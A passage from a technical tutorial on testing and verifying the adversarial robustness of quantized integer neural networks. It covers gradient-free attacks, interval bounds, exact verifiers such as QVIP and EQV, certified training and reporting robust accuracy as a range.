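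3. Widen the search. Double the number of steps until the result stops changing, then add random starts, a second loss, target classes and attacks made on the parent. These runs fail on different images, so merge them image by image.
4. Search without gradients, because a wrong surrogate can't mislead such a search.
5. Run an exact verifier on the images that are still unbroken. This comes last because one image can take hours.

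One part of a verifier, interval bounds (explained below), can be used much earlier because it takes only about as much computation as two forward passes. An image that the bounds prove robust needs no more attacks. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much each part of its tool, EQV, contributes. EQV combines interval bounds, a PGD-like search with the straight-through estimator, and an exact solver. The table gives the number of images, out of 100, still undecided after five minutes for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

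| Method | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver alone | 67 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| With interval bounds | 11 | 62 | 99 | 99 |
| With interval bounds and gradient search | 10 | 55 | 77 | 50 |

The interval bounds accounted for nearly all of the improvement at ε = 4, and the gradient search accounted for nearly all of it at ε = 16. The exact solver on its own decided almost no cases above ε = 4.

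Any attack found in step 4 or 5 can also help tune the gradient search. The tester now knows that the search missed an attack on that image, and can try other settings on it until the search succeeds. With those settings, the search may then find attacks on more of the remaining images.

### Searching without gradients

A gradient-free search needs only the network's scores, so it can run on the deployed integer network itself. Square Attack and the search on whole grey levels described earlier are two examples. IProp needs no gradient either, but it works from the weights of a binarized network and not just from its scores. A simple version takes a few lines of code:

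1. Start from the image with the lowest margin that the gradient search found.
2. Pick a random group of pixels and give each a new whole value inside the ball.
3. Run the integer network. Keep the new image if the margin has fallen or stayed the same.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller groups, and stop if the margin becomes negative.

On a low-bit network, many small changes have no effect on the scores, so it matters that the search keeps changes that leave the margin the same. If it required progress at every step, it would get stuck in the first flat region.

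When the best margin is only one or two units above zero, it's worth trying every change of one or two pixels to that image. At ε = 1, an MNIST digit allows at most 1,568 changes of one pixel by one grey level, and about 1.2 million changes of two pixels. Trying all the one-pixel changes takes almost no time, and trying all the two-pixel changes is practical for a few images.

If this search breaks many images that the gradient search did not, the gradient is probably still faulty and the tester should return to step 1. If it breaks none, that is weak evidence of robustness, because random changes in 784 dimensions are inefficient and a gradient-free search can miss narrow attacks just as PGD can.

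Some exact solvers also run a search of this kind. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) notes that Boolector begins with a fast, incomplete local search for a solution. If that search fails, Boolector translates the whole formula into true-or-false variables and solves it completely.

### Interval bounds

Interval analysis computes the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take inside the ball, layer by layer. Here is a small network adapted from the running example of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*. It has two stored inputs and two hidden neurons, all values are integers from 0 to 63, and every division rounds to the nearest integer:

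A = (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16 and B = (24x₁ + 17x₂)/16

correct score = (13A + 7B)/16 and rival's score = (12A + 5B)/16.

The original input (10, 2) gives A = 3 and B = 17, and the scores are 10 and 8. With ε = 4, x₁ can be anything from 6 to 14 and x₂ anything from 0 to 6. A is lowest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, because x₂ has a negative weight. The sum is then below zero, so the clamp raises it to 0.

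| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 27 |
| Correct score | 4 | 18 |
| Rival's score | 3 | 14 |

The interval bounds prove robustness only if the lowest correct score is above the highest rival score. Here those scores are 4 and 14, so the bounds prove nothing. Yet the network is robust at this input. Before rounding, the correct score leads by (A + 2B)/16, which is at least 18/16, and rounding can't eliminate a lead of more than 1. The interval method misses this because it bounds each score separately, combining a low A and B for one score with a high A and B for the other.

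Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, turn interval bounds into a complete method by cutting the ball into smaller boxes:

1. Put the whole ball on a list.
2. Take a box from the list and compute its bounds. If they prove that the answer can't change, discard the box.
3. Otherwise, run PGD inside the box, and stop if it finds an attack.
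4. If it finds none, cut the box in two along the pixel with the widest range, and put both halves on the list.

An empty list proves that the ball contains no attack. The procedure always ends, because the ball contains finitely many stored images and the bounds for a single image are exact. Interval methods for real-number networks are not guaranteed to end. The smaller boxes also help PGD find attacks. In the earlier one-pixel example, where the slope led away from the attack, two cuts produce the box from −1 to −0.5, and PGD reaches the attack from any point inside it.

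The weakness is that the number of boxes can approach the number of images in the ball. The procedure runs on graphics processors, which earlier solvers for integer networks could not use, but speed helps little when there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images.

### Faster exact solvers

Henzinger and colleagues used interval bounds to shrink the bit-vector formula of Giacobbe and colleagues. If a neuron's sum can never reach its lower or upper limit, the formula doesn't need a case for that limit. The bounds also show how many bits each sum needs. Without them, the sum in a 6-bit neuron with 784 inputs gets about 23 bits, but 10 are enough if the sum stays between −500 and 500. They also reused products, since 6x is 3x shifted by one bit.

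On MNIST at 6 bits and ε = 1, the new formula let the solver finish all 99 checks. The old formula let it finish 63, or 92 with a different underlying logic solver. The median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, though each median covers only the checks that finished. Almost all of the gain came from the interval bounds. Removing them cut the share of finished checks over all values of ε from 81% to 27%, while removing the reuse of products made hardly any difference.

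Zhang and colleagues replaced the bit-vector formula with an integer linear program, a set of linear constraints on whole-number variables. Their tool QVIP gives each neuron one 0-or-1 variable for every value it can output. One constraint requires exactly one of these variables to be 1, a second sets the output to the matching value, and two more keep the unrounded sum within half a step of that output. A 6-bit neuron would need 64 variables, but interval bounds remove most of them. In the small network above, A needs 9 and B 19.

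The table gives the share of checks that each of the two methods finished on 6-bit MNIST networks, with one processor thread and two hours per image.

| Hidden neurons | Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Bit-vector formula | 100% | 94% | 73% | 55% |
| 64 | QVIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 and 32 | Bit-vector formula | 42% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 64 and 32 | QVIP | 98% | 86% | 44% | 20% |

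A second hidden layer of only 32 neurons made both methods far slower. Henzinger and colleagues, who released the first network, say it has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, but Zhang and colleagues list it with a single layer of 64. The finished shares in the first row almost match those that Henzinger and colleagues published, so Henzinger and colleagues' results probably belong to the smaller network.

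Zhang and colleagues also varied the bit width. For the architecture with 64 and 32 hidden neurons, QVIP with 28 threads finished these shares within two hours:

| Bits | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 45% | 26% | 33% | 75% | 89% |
| 6 | 96% | 24% | 4% | 10% | 30% | 74% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

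At 4 and 6 bits, checks were hardest at medium ε. When ε is small, the bounds are tight and a proof is easy, and when ε is large, there are many attacks to find. The verifier is slowest, and least likely to finish, near the largest ε at which the image is still robust. PGD also misses attacks most often there, so these are the cases in which the tester most needs the verifier.

Zhang and colleagues' 8-bit and 10-bit networks were easier to check than their 6-bit one, although Giacobbe and colleagues had found that extra bits made checks slower. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks with simulated rounding, and those with more bits were more robust, so most of the images tested on those networks were probably far from the hard region.

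Such figures don't carry over to other networks, even of the same shape. On Zhang and colleagues' 8-bit network with 100 hidden neurons, QVIP took an average of 0.26 seconds per image at ε = 4. Huang and colleagues ran QVIP on a network of the same shape, but with different weights and a different quantization scheme. At ε = 4, 30 of 100 checks didn't finish within five minutes, and at ε = 8 none did.

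EQV handled larger networks. The table below gives its results with 30 minutes per image. Each cell shows the percentages of images that EQV proved robust, found an attack on, and left undecided.

| MNIST network | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 33 / 57 / 8 |
| Two hidden layers of 512 | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 | 0 / 22 / 78 |
| One small convolutional layer | 89 / 7 / 0 | 75 / 20 / 1 | 10 / 78 / 8 |

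Some rows add up to only 98 or 96, and the shortfall is the same at every ε, so the missing images are probably those that the network misclassified from the start. Huang and colleagues report that waiting 30 minutes instead of 5 made only a marginal difference to EQV.

These solve rates date from 2020 to 2023, and newer tools may do better. But the largest network in the table has just over a thousand neurons, not counting the input, and image classifiers built for phones are far bigger. A tester should try a verifier on ten images before planning a full run.

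### Are integer networks harder to verify in principle?

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard if the condition on its outputs can be any formula about their bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. It contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it also contains harder problems. Henzinger and colleagues took the theorem as a first sign that verifiers for quantized networks are slow for a fundamental reason.

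The proof starts from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, which asks whether statements such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that …" are true. With k "for every" variables, there are 2ᵏ cases to check. The proof packs them into one 2ᵏ-bit integer, one bit per case, and the output condition checks every case at once with bitwise operations. This works because the problem states the integers' width as a number, so for k = 20 the width of 1,048,576 bits takes only seven digits to write.

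No device has registers of that size. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that with fixed precision, the problem is NP-complete for both linear conditions and formulas about bits. It is also NP-complete for real-number networks. They attribute the jump to PSPACE to the richer language for conditions, not to quantization. But their results imply that the compact way of stating the width matters too, because the richer language alone doesn't cause the jump at fixed precision.

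Finding an attack on an 8-bit classifier requires only comparisons between scores, which are linear conditions, so its worst-case difficulty is broadly no greater than for a ReLU network. It is harder in practice because an 8-bit neuron has up to 256 flat steps, while a ReLU has only two linear pieces. Henzinger and colleagues explain that these extra steps make the linear-programming methods behind fast verifiers extremely inefficient.

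### Training a network that is easier to certify

If a verifier leaves too many images undecided, the tester may be able to ask for a network trained to be easier to verify. Lechner and colleagues train quantized networks on the interval bounds themselves. For each wrong class, their loss takes the highest possible score of that class minus the lowest possible score of the correct one, and counts the difference only if it is positive. In the small network above, the loss would be 14 − 4 = 10. Training pushes the loss towards zero, and when it reaches zero, the bounds normally prove the image robust.

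Their 8-bit MNIST network has seven layers, more than any network in the solver experiments above. It classified 99.2% of test images correctly, and the box-cutting method proved robustness for 98.8% at ε = 1 and 95.6% at ε = 4, with only 20 seconds per image. On Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding figures were 86.3%, 80.0% and 59.8%.

This result is mostly due to the training. At ε = 4 on Fashion-MNIST, one pass of interval bounds and PGD left 19.2% of images undecided, and splitting the ball into boxes reduced this only to 18.5%. A tester can't expect the verifier alone to achieve the same result on a network trained in the ordinary way.

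The method failed on CIFAR-10. One version of the network had 83.1% accuracy, but the verifier could not prove it robust on any image, even at ε = 1. A version trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was proved robust on 34.1% of images, but its accuracy fell to 39.6%. Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to the many neurons whose bounds reached the limits of the integer range. The clamp has a slope of zero there, so the training gradient vanished.

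### Robust accuracy as a range

A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, and a verifier's proof shows that one is. Together they give a lower and an upper limit:

images proved robust / all images ≤ robust accuracy ≤ (images classified correctly − images broken) / all images.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs. The network classifies 940 correctly, the attack breaks 120 of these, and the verifier proves 700 of the remaining 820 robust. The last 120 are unresolved, so robust accuracy lies between 70% and 82%. Reporting only "82% under attack" would count all the unresolved inputs as robust.

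The same numbers limit how much the search can have missed. It found attacks on 120 inputs and left another 120 unresolved, so it missed at most half of the inputs that have an attack, and possibly none. Suppose the verifier then finds attacks on 30 of the unresolved inputs. The upper limit on robust accuracy falls to 79%, and the search must have missed at least 30 of 150 attackable inputs, or 20%. The verifier's attacks would show that the search is incomplete on this network, which can't be learned from the search's results alone.

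A range can be too wide to be useful. For the network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, Huang and colleagues' results at ε = 8 put robust accuracy between 16% and 98%. For the network with 100 hidden neurons, both limits are 89%.

When the verifier is too slow to check every unbroken image, the tester can check a random sample. If the verifier decides 100 of 820 images and finds attacks on 4, the search probably missed attacks on about 33 of the 820, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 81. This works only if nearly every check in the sample finishes, because unfinished checks tend to be the borderline cases. The limits of 70% and 82% apply only to the 1,000 inputs in the test. If those are a random sample of future inputs, sampling error adds two to three percentage points at either end.

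Another option is to report the largest ε at which each image is robust. A verifier can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, since an image that is robust at one ε is robust at every smaller one. QVIP found this value for 68 of 100 images on a 6-bit network, with an average of 9 grey levels, and for 59 on a 4-bit network, with an average of 5. The averages leave out images that reached the time limit, so the comparison between the two networks is only approximate.

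A report should count finished checks separately from robust images, because a check can also finish by finding an attack. Lechner and colleagues' comparison table lists 99% robust accuracy for the earlier bit-vector solver on a network whose standard accuracy is 97.1%, which is impossible on the same images. They explain that the solver checked only part of the test set. But several of their figures also match the numbers of finished checks that Henzinger and colleagues had published, such as 76 of 100 Fashion-MNIST images at ε = 1 and 18 of 50 at ε = 4, so these may not be shares of robust images.

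### What the report must state

When an attack finds nothing and the report omits its settings, a reader can't tell whether the network is robust or the search was weak. The published comparisons of IFGSM with exact methods left out the step size and restarts, and it is still unclear why IFGSM missed attacks that the exact methods found. The table continues the invented example.

| Item | Example |
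|---|---|
| Inputs | First 1,000 test images, 940 classified correctly |
| ε and its units | 2 grey levels out of 255, limits included |
| Step size and iterations | 1 grey level, 100 steps, clipped around the original image |
| Restarts | The original image and 20 random starts |
| Losses and scaling | Cross-entropy on rescaled scores, then the margin loss |
| Surrogate | Slope 1 for rounding, true slope for the clamp |
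| Gradient-free search | 10,000 forward passes per unbroken image |
| Network that confirmed the attacks | The deployed 8-bit network, on saved images |
| Ties between classes | Count as correct |
| Verifier and timeouts | Name and version, one hour per image, 120 timeouts |

The phrase "limits included" matters because Lechner and colleagues define robustness with changes strictly smaller than ε. For whole grey levels and ε = 1, that definition would allow only the original image, although their algorithm searches the full range from −1 to 1. The treatment of ties also varies. Zhang and colleagues give a tie to the class listed first, so whether a tie counts as a success depends on the order of the classes.

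The tester should report which arithmetic the verifier assumed. Henzinger and colleagues' formula rounds down, while Zhang and colleagues' and Huang and colleagues' formulas round to the nearest integer, with ties going up. Huang and colleagues add that earlier verifiers supported only simplified quantization schemes, not the one in PyTorch. The tester should therefore compare the scores of the verifier's model with those of the deployed network before relying on a proof, as with the simulation used for the attack.

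For each unresolved image, the report can list the lowest margin that any search reached. On an integer network, a margin of 1 means a single step in one score would produce a tie, so those images should be searched first if more computing time becomes available. An image with a high margin still counts as unresolved, because a high margin does not prove that no adversarial example exists.
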